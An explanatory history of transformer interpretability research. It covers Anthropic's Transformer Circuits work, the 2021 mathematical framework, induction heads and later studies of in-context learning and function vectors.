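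*Distill*'s 2019 discussion of adversarial examples illustrates that last point. In it, Goh and Nakkiran objected to experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who replied. However, the discussion also supports having something like a journal, because somebody had to invite the critics and publish their comments alongside the reply. Colleagues whom authors choose themselves are more likely to share their assumptions, and authors can ignore their comments. A researcher outside the large laboratories may have nobody suitable to ask. Self-publication later became one source of friction between the new field and academic researchers.

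### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Olah had moved from Google to OpenAI in 2018 and led its interpretability team until December 2020. He was part of a group that left around then to start Anthropic, along with Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. The rest of Olah's team apparently stayed at OpenAI. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the new company's research software, has 25 Anthropic authors, but none of the four colleagues Olah had named in mid-2020 (Cammarata, Goh, Michael Petrov and Ludwig Schubert) is among them. These four kept publishing with Olah for a few months, and five of the nine Circuits articles came out after he left. At Anthropic he started again with new colleagues, including Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson.

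Anthropic had 17 staff and no office when Olah discussed it in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an 80,000 Hours interview released in August 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder with a long-standing interest in AI safety, had led its first funding round. Olah described the company's "big bet on interpretability" as unusual. Amodei later recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the founders had made interpretability central from the start and focused it on language models.

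Olah's main argument was that companies were going to build larger models anyway, and that large models had problems small ones did not. For example, some of the largest language models gave false answers to questions even when other tests showed they had the right information. Researchers couldn't study this in a small model that could barely produce a coherent sentence. He estimated that safety researchers who relied on other people's models were one to three years behind the newest ones. Even a team inside a company that trained large models might be six months to a year behind if it did not work closely with the people training them.

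He also had a scientific reason. As researchers make language models larger, the average loss falls smoothly, but particular abilities, such as some kinds of arithmetic, can appear suddenly. He suspected that a circuit changed abruptly at those points and hoped to find it.

Olah took seriously the objection that Anthropic, by training large models, would speed up the race that worried its founders. He answered that many others were already in the race, and that safety research might be 20 times as effective on the largest models, which would outweigh a little acceleration. The figure of 20 was an illustrative guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. He also argued that if the world needed a large slowdown, it would take strong evidence of danger to bring one about, and only people working with large models could supply that evidence.

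Anthropic's first interpretability results only weakly support the argument about access. Its first major paper, published in December 2021, analysed transformers small enough for a university group to train. The argument applies better to the later work on Claude, which outsiders could not have done.

Olah called the difficulty of scaling to large models the main drawback of the approach. The curve circuit was the largest anyone had carefully understood, and the largest language models had millions of times as many weights. He hoped repeated patterns would shorten the work, and that people would be willing to put a great deal of labour into checking a model if enough depended on it.

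### The Transformer Circuits site

In December 2021 the team launched Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The site is named after the *Distill* thread and links to it as the first entry in its history. Along with the first paper, the site offered exercises, rough video talks and descriptions of two internal tools. Like *Distill* articles, its papers are web pages with interactive diagrams.

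The first tool, Garcon, let researchers experiment on models too large for a single computer. A researcher can load a small network into a notebook and read any activation directly, but a large language model may be spread over many processors on several machines. With Garcon, the researcher writes a short function and attaches it to a named point in the model, such as the neurons of layer 4. As the model runs, the function receives the activations at that point and can save them or return altered ones for the rest of the run to use. For example, it can perform an ablation by setting one neuron's activation to zero.

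The function runs on the same machines as the model, which makes large searches much faster. To find the ten pieces of text that most activate each neuron, a researcher might have to go through millions of examples. Keeping a running top ten beside each layer and returning only that is orders of magnitude faster than sending every activation back. Garcon took about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems. Elhage and colleagues used it for nearly all their interpretability work, even on models small enough for a notebook, because they could get their first graph much sooner when the model was already loaded.

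The second tool, PySvelte, continued *Distill*'s emphasis on diagrams. Researchers train and analyse networks in Python, but the best tools for interactive graphics are made for the web. PySvelte (Anthropic, 2021) lets researchers build a diagram with web tools and open it from Python, so they can use it during the research as well as in the finished paper. The public version had only one ready-made diagram, which showed which tokens a transformer's attention heads attend to, and Anthropic did not maintain the library.

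In May 2023 the team added informal updates, short notes on early results and on points too minor for a paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeats the request. *Distill*'s editors had wanted a way to share early results in 2018, and the notes provide one, though by the standards of *Research Debt* they also add to the field's undigested ideas. Carter, who had joined Anthropic by then, was an author of one of the 2024 notes.

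The Transformer Circuits site differs most from *Distill* in who can take part. *Distill*'s editors had valued a neutral place to publish, because an article on one organisation's blog looks like that organisation's property and may put off collaborators elsewhere. The Transformer Circuits site carries Anthropic's name and has no counterpart to the open Slack channel, although some of its papers include invited comments and replications from outside researchers. Outsiders could download InceptionV1 and check a claim about one of its neurons, but they could not do this with Anthropic's large models because the company kept the weights private.

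## A mathematical description of small transformers, 2021

In the first research paper on Anthropic's new site, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers, while GPT-3 has 96. They wanted to read a language model's algorithm from its weights, as Olah's team had done with the curve detectors. But transformers have parts that InceptionV1 lacks, so they first rewrote the transformer's formula as a sum of separate paths from the input to the output. They acknowledged that most of the mathematics was already known, and that Dong and others had derived the same paths while studying what such networks can express. Their paper was new in using this mathematics to explain trained models.

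### From tokens to predictions

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, using a table W_E that the model learns in training. Most of the small models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and used 768 numbers for each. If t is a vector with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else, the product W_E t is that token's embedding.

The model keeps one such vector for every position in the text, and each layer changes it only by adding something. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Ordinary transformers alternate two kinds of layer. An *attention layer* consists of several attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. An *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons much like those in InceptionV1 and works on each position separately. After the last layer, another learned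 table, the *unembedding* W_U, converts the vector into 50,000 scores, one for each token that might come next. These scores are the *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(logit of k) / Σ exp(logit of m), summed over all tokens m.

Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Since the layers only add, the final vector is the embedding x₀ plus the outputs o₁, o₂ and so on of all the layers, and the logits are a sum as well:

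logits = W_U x₀ + W_U o₁ + W_U o₂ + …

Each layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so researchers can calculate how much a single head adds directly to the logit of any word.

In 2020, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, had used the same structure in a method called the *logit lens*. It multiplies the residual stream by W_U partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, this often gave a sensible guess at the next token in the middle layers, which later layers refined. Elhage and colleagues thought the stream was the wrong thing to study because it is only a total, and preferred to trace each contribution back to its source. The logit lens also works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which it produced nothing interpretable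 before layer 21. The paper's remedy was to train a small correction for each layer that converts the layer's vector into a form W_U can decode.

The residual stream is hard to study directly because it carries information between far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the stream has to carry their information to just as many neurons in later layers. Elhage found signs that some neurons and attention heads free up room by reading information from the stream and adding its negative.

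The individual numbers in the stream also have no obvious meaning. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting every table that reads from it or adds to it, would leave the model's predictions unchanged. A neuron in an MLP layer is different because a nonlinear function acts on its number alone. In March 2023, however, Anthropic reported that individual coordinates of the stream do stand out in practice. Its researchers tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common version of gradient descent that scales the step for each parameter separately. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda treats this as a matter of degree.

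### A table of word pairs

The simplest possible transformer has no layers. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it:

logits = W_U W_E t.

This model cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is estimate how often each token follows the current one. Linguists call a pair of neighbouring tokens a *bigram*, and W_U W_E is a 50,000 by 50,000 table of bigram scores. For example, "Obama" can have a high score after "Barack".

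The full table has 2.5 billion entries, but W_U and W_E together have only about 77 million weights, so the model can store only an approximation. When Daniel Filan interviewed Nanda for the podcast AXRP (2023), he asked whether multiplying W_U and W_E hides something important about how the model compresses the information. Nanda guessed that the errors from compression were mostly noise, which the softmax helps to clean up. He preferred to interpret the tokens at either end and treat the 768 numbers in between as compressed storage. But he admitted that this would fail if a model used the compression to hide something from researchers.

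The term W_U W_E remains in the formula for every larger transformer, where it is the *direct path* from the current token to the prediction. There it only has to supply the word pairs that the rest of the model does not account for. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) later looked for the parts of trained models, with up to a billion parameters, that predict bigrams. These parts could make up less than 0.2 per cent of the parameters and still be critical to performance. They were concentrated in the first MLP layer, which the models in the 2021 paper did not have, so multiplying W_U by W_E in an ordinary transformer would probably miss much of what it has learned about bigrams.

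### What an attention head does

The next model has a single attention layer and no MLP layer. From the stream xᵢ at position i, each head computes a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xᵢ and a value W_V xᵢ, usually with 64 numbers each. It multiplies the query at position i, entry by entry, by the key at each position j up to and including i, and adds up the products to get a score for each j. A softmax turns these scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Researchers say position i *attends* to position j if Aᵢⱼ is large. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth table, W_O, and adds it to the stream at position i.

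Programmers use these four tables because they make the calculation fast. Elhage and colleagues multiplied them together in pairs to make it easier to understand:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K,

output(i) = Σ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, summed over j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

Doubling W_K and halving W_Q changes every key and query but none of the attention scores. Keys and queries therefore have no meaning by themselves, and only the product W_QK matters. The same is true of values and the product W_OV.

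In this form, separate matrices determine where a head gets its information (W_QK) and what it does with that information (W_OV). Every position that attends to a given token receives the same vector from it, scaled by the attention weight Aᵢⱼ. If researchers record these weights for a text and hold them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the tokens, however many layers it has.

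In the one-layer model, the stream that the heads receive is just the embedding, so the whole model is

logits(i) = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼ W_U W_OV W_E tⱼ, summed over heads and positions j.

Each head can therefore be described by two tables with a row and a column for every token. The *QK circuit*, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. The *OV circuit*, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of every possible next token. The models also add positional information when computing queries and keys, which lets a few heads attend mainly by distance, for instance to the previous token.

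### Skip-trigrams and their errors

Together, the two circuits link three tokens, as in "keep … in mind". When the current token is "in", the head attends to the earlier "keep", which raises the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues called this pattern a *skip-trigram* and found many by searching the tables for large entries. Some make sense only with outside knowledge. If "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

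Most heads mainly copied tokens. When a head attended to a token, it raised that token's logit where the token was a plausible continuation. One form of copying comes from the way text is split into tokens. The name "Ralph" is often one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predicted "alph".

The team used eigenvalues to count the copying heads without inspecting billions of entries. A vector v is an eigenvector of a table M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. When M is an OV circuit and λ is positive, v describes a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. Random tables have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in one model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to indicate substantial copying.

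This is strong evidence but not proof, as the team acknowledged. Consider an invented vocabulary of two tokens and the table

| Effect on | From token 1 | From token 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Token 2 | −3 | 4 |

The matrix has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet attending to token 1 lowers that token's own logit. The team therefore also looked through the tables by hand and checked the entries that show each token's effect on itself, which were strongly skewed toward positive values.

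The separation into two circuits causes a characteristic error. Suppose "in" and "at" both attend to "keep" with a weight of 0.5, and full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay". The head then correctly adds 2 to "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also to "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". It can't avoid this because the OV circuit does not depend on which token is attending. The direct path could compensate by lowering "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, even one about ships, where "bay" is more plausible.

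Elhage and colleagues called these errors "bugs" and found them throughout the tables, though they chose the most interesting ones to publish. They presented the bugs as an early example of using a model's weights to explain its failures. The tables show that a head pushes the model towards the wrong phrase, but the team had not measured how much this harmed the model's predictions or checked whether larger models have the same problem.

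The team concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained in the one-layer model. They compared it to an enormous linear regression, which people can understand in principle but could never hold in their heads. This is nearly right, but the weights Aᵢⱼ complicate it because, as the team noted in passing, the softmax depends on every token up to the current one. Suppose "keep" has a score of 2 and five other tokens have scores of 0. The share of attention that "keep" receives is e² / (e² + 5), or about 0.6. If one of the other tokens had a score of 5 instead, the share would fall to about 0.05, and "keep … in mind" would almost disappear although none of its own entries had changed. The tables therefore show what a head tends to do, but its effect in a particular text depends on what else the text contains.

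### Heads that use the output of other heads

With a second attention layer, a head no longer receives only embeddings. The stream now also contains whatever the first layer's heads have added, and this can affect a second-layer head in three ways:

- *Q-composition* changes its queries, and so what the current position attends to.
- *K-composition* changes its keys, and so which earlier positions attract attention.
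- *V-composition* changes its values, and so what information it moves.

Nanda, who helped to name them, illustrated all three on AXRP with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". In this hypothetical example, earlier layers have recorded at "of" that the text needs a city, and at "Tower" that this is a famous landmark and that it is in Paris. A later head could use the need for a city in its query, the landmark in its key, and Paris in its value. In an ordinary transformer, MLP layers could supply some of this information.

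V-composition is the simplest to describe mathematically. When head 2 moves something that head 1 has already moved, the pair acts like one new head with the attention pattern A²A¹ and the table W_OV² W_OV¹ (the superscripts label the heads and are not powers). Elhage and colleagues called this a *virtual attention head*. For example, if one head finds subjects and another finds the previous clause, the virtual head could attend to the subject of the previous clause.

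As a model gains layers, its virtual heads quickly become too numerous to study. A model with two layers of 12 heads has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair of heads. With ten such layers, the number of paths is 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion. By 2023 Nanda agreed that nobody could interpret a fully expanded model and said the aim was to find the few paths that matter.

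The team used an ingenious ablation to find out whether the 144 pairs mattered in its two-layer model. A virtual head is a term in an equation, so no single activation stands for it and researchers can't just set one to zero. Instead, they ran the model on the same text several times:

1. They saved all the attention patterns, and kept them fixed from then on.
2. They recorded what each head would have added to the stream but added zero instead. Only the direct path reached the output.
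3. They added the outputs saved in step 2, which the heads had computed from embeddings alone. This brought in the paths through a single head.
4. They repeated the process with the outputs saved in step 3, which brought in the paths through two heads.

The loss fell only slightly at the last step, so the virtual heads contributed little. Because the experiment held the attention patterns fixed, it could not measure Q- or K-composition, which work by changing those patterns.

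For those, the team compared sizes. If a second-layer head makes use of what a first-layer head adds to the stream, the product of their tables should be large relative to the tables themselves. For K-composition the measure was

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. They subtracted the value expected for random tables. Most pairs of heads scored lower than random tables would. The exceptions were several second-layer heads that all showed K-composition with the same first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token.

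### How an induction head works

The second-layer heads in these pairs were *induction heads*, which Olah had discovered. They continue repeated text. If "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, an induction head raises the logit of B.

A head in a one-layer model can't do this in general. In "James Bond met James", the last "James" should attend to "Bond" because "Bond" came after "James" before. But in a one-layer model, the key at "Bond" depends only on that token and its position. It is the same whether the previous word was "James" or "Brooke". The two-layer model solves the problem in four steps:

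1. At "Bond", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "James" and adds a vector to the stream that means "the previous token was James".
2. At the second "James", the induction head computes a query from the current token.
3. It computes its keys from the vectors that the previous-token head has added. The key at "Bond" matches the query, so the second "James" attends to "Bond".
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "Bond".

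Only the key uses the output of another head, so this is K-composition. If W_OVᵖ belongs to the previous-token head, the important part of the score is

score(i, j) ≈ (W_E tᵢ)ᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖ W_E tⱼ₋₁,

which is large if the token before position j is the same as the token at position i.

Each text given to Anthropic's models begins with a special marker, and the induction heads attend to this marker when the current token has no earlier match in the text.

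| Token | Previous token, as recorded in the stream | Score from the second "James" | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start marker | none | 4 | 0.018 |
| James | start marker | 0 | under 0.001 |
| Bond | James | 8 | 0.981 |
| met | Bond | 0 | under 0.001 |
| James | met | 0 | under 0.001 |

If the OV circuit adds 5 to the logit of a token that receives all of the head's attention, the head adds about 4.9 to the logit of "Bond", which multiplies its odds by more than 130. If the last token were "Moneypenny", nothing would match, so about 93 per cent of the attention would go to the start marker and the head would add almost nothing.

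The team first saw this behaviour on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where the heads helped complete names such as "Dursley" that the model splits into several tokens. One paragraph is weak evidence, so the team also gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Learned word associations could not help there, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

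The explanation requires the induction head's OV circuit to copy and the table in the score formula to match identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In the weights, every induction head had very positive values on both measures. The team considered whether this was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition. But a table can be large without having positive eigenvalues, so choosing the heads this way did not guarantee the result.

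Induction heads also show how attention patterns can mislead. Someone who saw only that "James" attended to "Bond" would miss the role of the first "James" and of the previous-token head. A gradient-based method, such as a saliency map, might miss it too, because the slope of an attention weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which shrinks toward zero as A approaches 1. In the example, the slope at "Bond" is only about 0.02, compared with 0.25 when A is 0.5.

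Induction heads can work in at least one other way. In the version described in *induction heads illustrated*, a first-layer head attends from the second "James" to the first and copies its position. The second-layer head then uses Q-composition to attend to the token after the first "James". This requires the residual stream to contain positional information, which Anthropic's small models supplied only to the queries and keys. Such heads also seem to form less easily, because they have to do arithmetic on positions.

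### Corrections to the two-layer account

The team originally reported that the only significant composition in the two-layer model was K-composition with the previous-token head. Olah later added a correction after finding a bug in the software that measured composition. To save time, the software reversed the order of some of the matrices it multiplied. This is safe when calculating eigenvalues, but it can change the size of a product. For example, suppose P has a 1 in its top right corner, Q has a 1 in its top left corner, and all their other entries are 0. Then PQ is all zeros, but QP contains a 1.

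The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the kind of composition found in induction heads and to filter out most other kinds. The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The four steps above therefore do occur in the model, but they leave out some of its composition.

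Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, reached a similar conclusion about another two-layer model. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, they tested a simple version of the explanation by replacing activations that should not matter if it were correct. According to Nanda, the heads did much worse when they could match only a single token, and better when they could also use the tokens around it, because a repeated "Red cat found in" is much stronger evidence that the text is repeating itself than a repeated "in". Matching several tokens also requires Q-composition, since the query has to include the words before the current one. Nanda had not checked the results himself, but he thought the original claim that only K-composition mattered was "probably just wrong". The Redwood researchers did not find a complete explanation that people could understand either.

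Measuring composition has also proved difficult. The ratio of sizes shows how strongly two heads could interact, but not whether they do on real text. *formalizing composition* proposed a definition based on which directions one head adds to and the other reads from, but it turned out to be too coarse for real models.

### What the small models left out

The largest omission was the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Their neurons apply GELU, a smooth nonlinear function similar to ReLU, so researchers can't multiply together the tables of weights on either side of it as they can for attention heads. The formulas still show which tokens excite a neuron in the first layer and which logits a neuron in the last layer raises. But this helps only if the neuron has a recognisable meaning, and the team could rarely find one. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers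 attributed this largely to superposition. Many attention heads also work together with MLP layers, so the 2021 methods could probably explain well under a third of a normal model.

The team also left *layer normalisation* out of the equations, although the models used it. Before each layer reads the stream, this step subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides them by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division can be merged into the neighbouring tables. The division rescales all the contributions at a position by the same factor, so they keep their proportions within a layer. But the factor differs between layers, which makes it hard to compare paths through different layers.

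Elhage and colleagues left for a later paper the question of whether any of this applied to large models. They said only that they had seen many induction heads, built in the same basic way, in large models, and that these seemed important for learning from context.

In a July 2025 update from Anthropic, Olah restated the paper's main ideas in terms of features instead of eigenvalues. If X is a feature such as "the current token is James", let prev(X) mean that X was true of the previous token, and let say(X) be a feature that makes the model produce a token with property X. The heads then have short descriptions:

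| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Copying head | turns X into say(X) |
| Previous-token head | turns X into prev(X) |
| Induction head, QK circuit | matches X at the current token with prev(X) at an earlier one |
| Induction head, OV circuit | turns X into say(X) |

Olah said the team relied on eigenvalues in 2021 because it had no way to extract features from superposition. In a small model, the embeddings serve as a rough list of the features X and the unembeddings as a list of the features say(X). The OV circuit of a copying head therefore has its large entries where the input and output tokens are the same, which makes the eigenvalues positive. The restated version also covers the more complex matching revealed by the correction. If the current token follows Y, the query can match a key two places after an earlier Y. The update reinterprets the old results without adding new measurements.

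The restatement matters more for large models, where a head may match a meaning instead of a particular token. In the same month, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for explaining why a head attends where it does from how features at the two positions interact. The 2021 QK circuit also explained a head's attention by what it matches at the two positions, but used tokens instead of features.

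## Induction heads and learning from context, 2022

Elhage and colleagues had explained induction heads in a two-layer model, but left open whether such heads matter in large ones. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most of what large language models learn from the text they are given. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later experiments support the narrower claim that induction heads explain much of how models repeat earlier text but much less of how they learn a new task from examples.

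### Two meanings of in-context learning

A language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, but its predictions still improve as the prompt gets longer. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Some measure it by giving the model a few worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and checking whether it answers "Cairo". This is *few-shot learning*, which became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020. Others measure how much lower the model's loss is late in an ordinary text than early in it.

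Olsson and her colleagues chose the second approach because it did not depend on which tasks they picked, though they acknowledged that it cannot isolate any specific ability. They defined the score as

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

averaged over many texts. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. Their trained models scored about −0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, a typical correct token got roughly one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

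The team could not read circuits from the weights of models with MLP layers, so it defined induction heads by their behaviour. A head had to pass two tests on random tokens:

- *Prefix matching*: The model processes a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times. The score is the average share of attention that each token gives to the tokens that came right after its earlier copies.
- *Copying*: The researchers calculate which logits the head raises directly. The score, from −1 to 1, depends on how much of the increase goes to the token the head attends to.

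In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measurements taken from the weights.

The team studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Most were small models with one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. Anthropic trained these small models for the project and saved each one at 200 points during training. Six larger models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, but the team had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each.

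### An abrupt change early in training

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly. At first, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th. Within a short period between 1 and 5 billion tokens into training, the gap grew to about 0.4, and it stayed there until the end. Induction heads formed in the same period. The overall loss, which otherwise fell more and more slowly, briefly fell faster and left a bump in the curve. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

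The team called this the *phase change*, by analogy with melting ice. To find out what had changed, they compared the models' predictions before and after it on the opening of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at completing "Dursley" after the name had already appeared. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would cause exactly this mistake, so the example is stronger evidence than the timing alone that induction heads were involved in the change.

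Still, induction heads and the improvement in learning from context could have appeared together because a third change caused both. The researchers suggested that a model might develop a general ability to combine its layers at this point, making induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also could not time the changes precisely, because they had only about 15 saved copies of each large model. The score for learning from context stayed steady afterwards, but the mechanism behind it may have changed.

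Oddly, the score was also about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Few-shot learning, by contrast, improves greatly with size, so the score largely did not measure whatever makes large models better at it.

### Changing the architecture and removing heads

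For a more direct test, the team altered the transformer so that an induction head would not need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The altered models mixed each key with the previous one:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1),

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. In "James Bond met James", the key at "Bond" now carries some information about "James", so a single layer is enough. One-layer models with these *smeared keys* went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

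This experiment is an intervention, so it rules out coincidence. But smeared keys would help any mechanism that uses the previous token, and the team concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. Bigger models could also have other such mechanisms.

The strongest evidence came from ablation. In the small models, the researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero, keeping the attention patterns fixed as in the 2021 experiment. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations across heads and stages of training. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

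Removing most of the other heads improved the score. The team's explanation was that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so damaging the model's general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. A model can therefore get a better score by becoming worse at the 50th token, so the score alone is a poor measure of ability.

Ablation is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, where removing a head can disrupt neurons that depend on its output. The team had no ablations for its six larger models. The compute needed to test every head grows roughly as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, so a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much.

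Two outside researchers checked parts of the work before publication. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple rule that attended to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none. The rule avoided about 65 per cent of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. Matching two tokens instead of one avoided another 10 per cent. Tom Lieberum, a student in Amsterdam, found heads that behaved like induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

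### From copying to looser matches

Repeating a sequence word for word is a small part of what people mean by learning from context, so Olsson and her colleagues looked in their 13-billion-parameter model for induction heads that did something more abstract. They described one that helped with translation. Given a sentence in English and then in French, it attended to the English word whose translation came next, even where the word order differed.

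Another head handled a made-up classification task. Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ended in a number labelling that combination, as in "July bird: 0" or "blue cherry: 3". At the colon, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same kind, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to a different category. Both heads also passed the prefix-matching test on random tokens; the translation head scored 0.85 and the classification head 0.94.

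The team proposed that an induction head working on more abstract representations could complete "A B … A" with B even when the two As are only similar. This is plausible, and the two examples are hard to dismiss as accidents, but Olah found them by searching, and neither shows how much of the model's few-shot ability depends on such heads. The translation head's copying score was only 0.20, and the team guessed that later layers had to process its output further.

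Their last argument was continuity. Large and small models went through similar changes, so the simplest assumption was that the same mechanism caused them. The researchers graded their own evidence, listing the strongest they had for each claim:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
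| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is unusually clear about where its causal evidence ends. It rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium". That seems generous, since the evidence consists of a few checkpoints of each model and an analogy with smaller models.

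### Why the heads form suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on a small artificial task. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters with random labels, then a character of the same kind as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. It first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which made it right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

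During training, they used *clamping*, which holds part of the computation at its correct value from the start while the rest learns. This let them study three parts separately: passing information forward from the previous token, matching the current character to that information, and copying the label. When the other two parts were clamped, copying improved smoothly and matching improved almost smoothly, so the jump came from learning the parts together.

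A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then raises a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc).

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, and then all three speed up together. The real parts also responded separately to the data, since more kinds of character slowed the matching and more labels slowed the copying.

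This result explains the jump without assuming a hidden event in training. It also makes Olsson's worry about a common cause more concrete, because other mechanisms could use the same previous-token heads and so appear at about the same time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used an even simpler model, reduced its training to 19 quantities, and found that three of them, which make up an induction head, were enough to reproduce the drop in loss.

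Singh and colleagues also found that removing heads one at a time can mislead researchers, as it can with units in image classifiers. The strongest of the eight heads in the second layer could reach 98 per cent accuracy by itself. Yet removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the weaker heads together could replace it.

### Few-shot tasks and function vectors

The first direct tests on few-shot tasks in larger models favoured induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, two openly available models. They replaced the outputs of the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by averages, and did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In one task, Llama had to tell letter sequences such as "X H X H" from random ones after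 ten examples:

| Heads removed | Induction heads | Random heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| 3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. On ordinary language tasks, removing 1 per cent of the heads also took away much of the benefit of seeing examples. For instance, on a test of whether sentences were subjective, the benefit fell by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent when random heads were removed instead.

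In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argued that such experiments had attributed the effects of other heads to induction heads. Two groups had found *function vectors*, compact representations of a task that researchers can extract from certain heads and add back to the model. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then give the model prompts with the answers shuffled, insert the average, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. A head that raises it substantially apparently carries information about which task to do.

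Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both measures, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated, and typical function-vector heads scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Removing many induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too.

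To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, researchers removed the induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing the function-vector heads reduced it greatly. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

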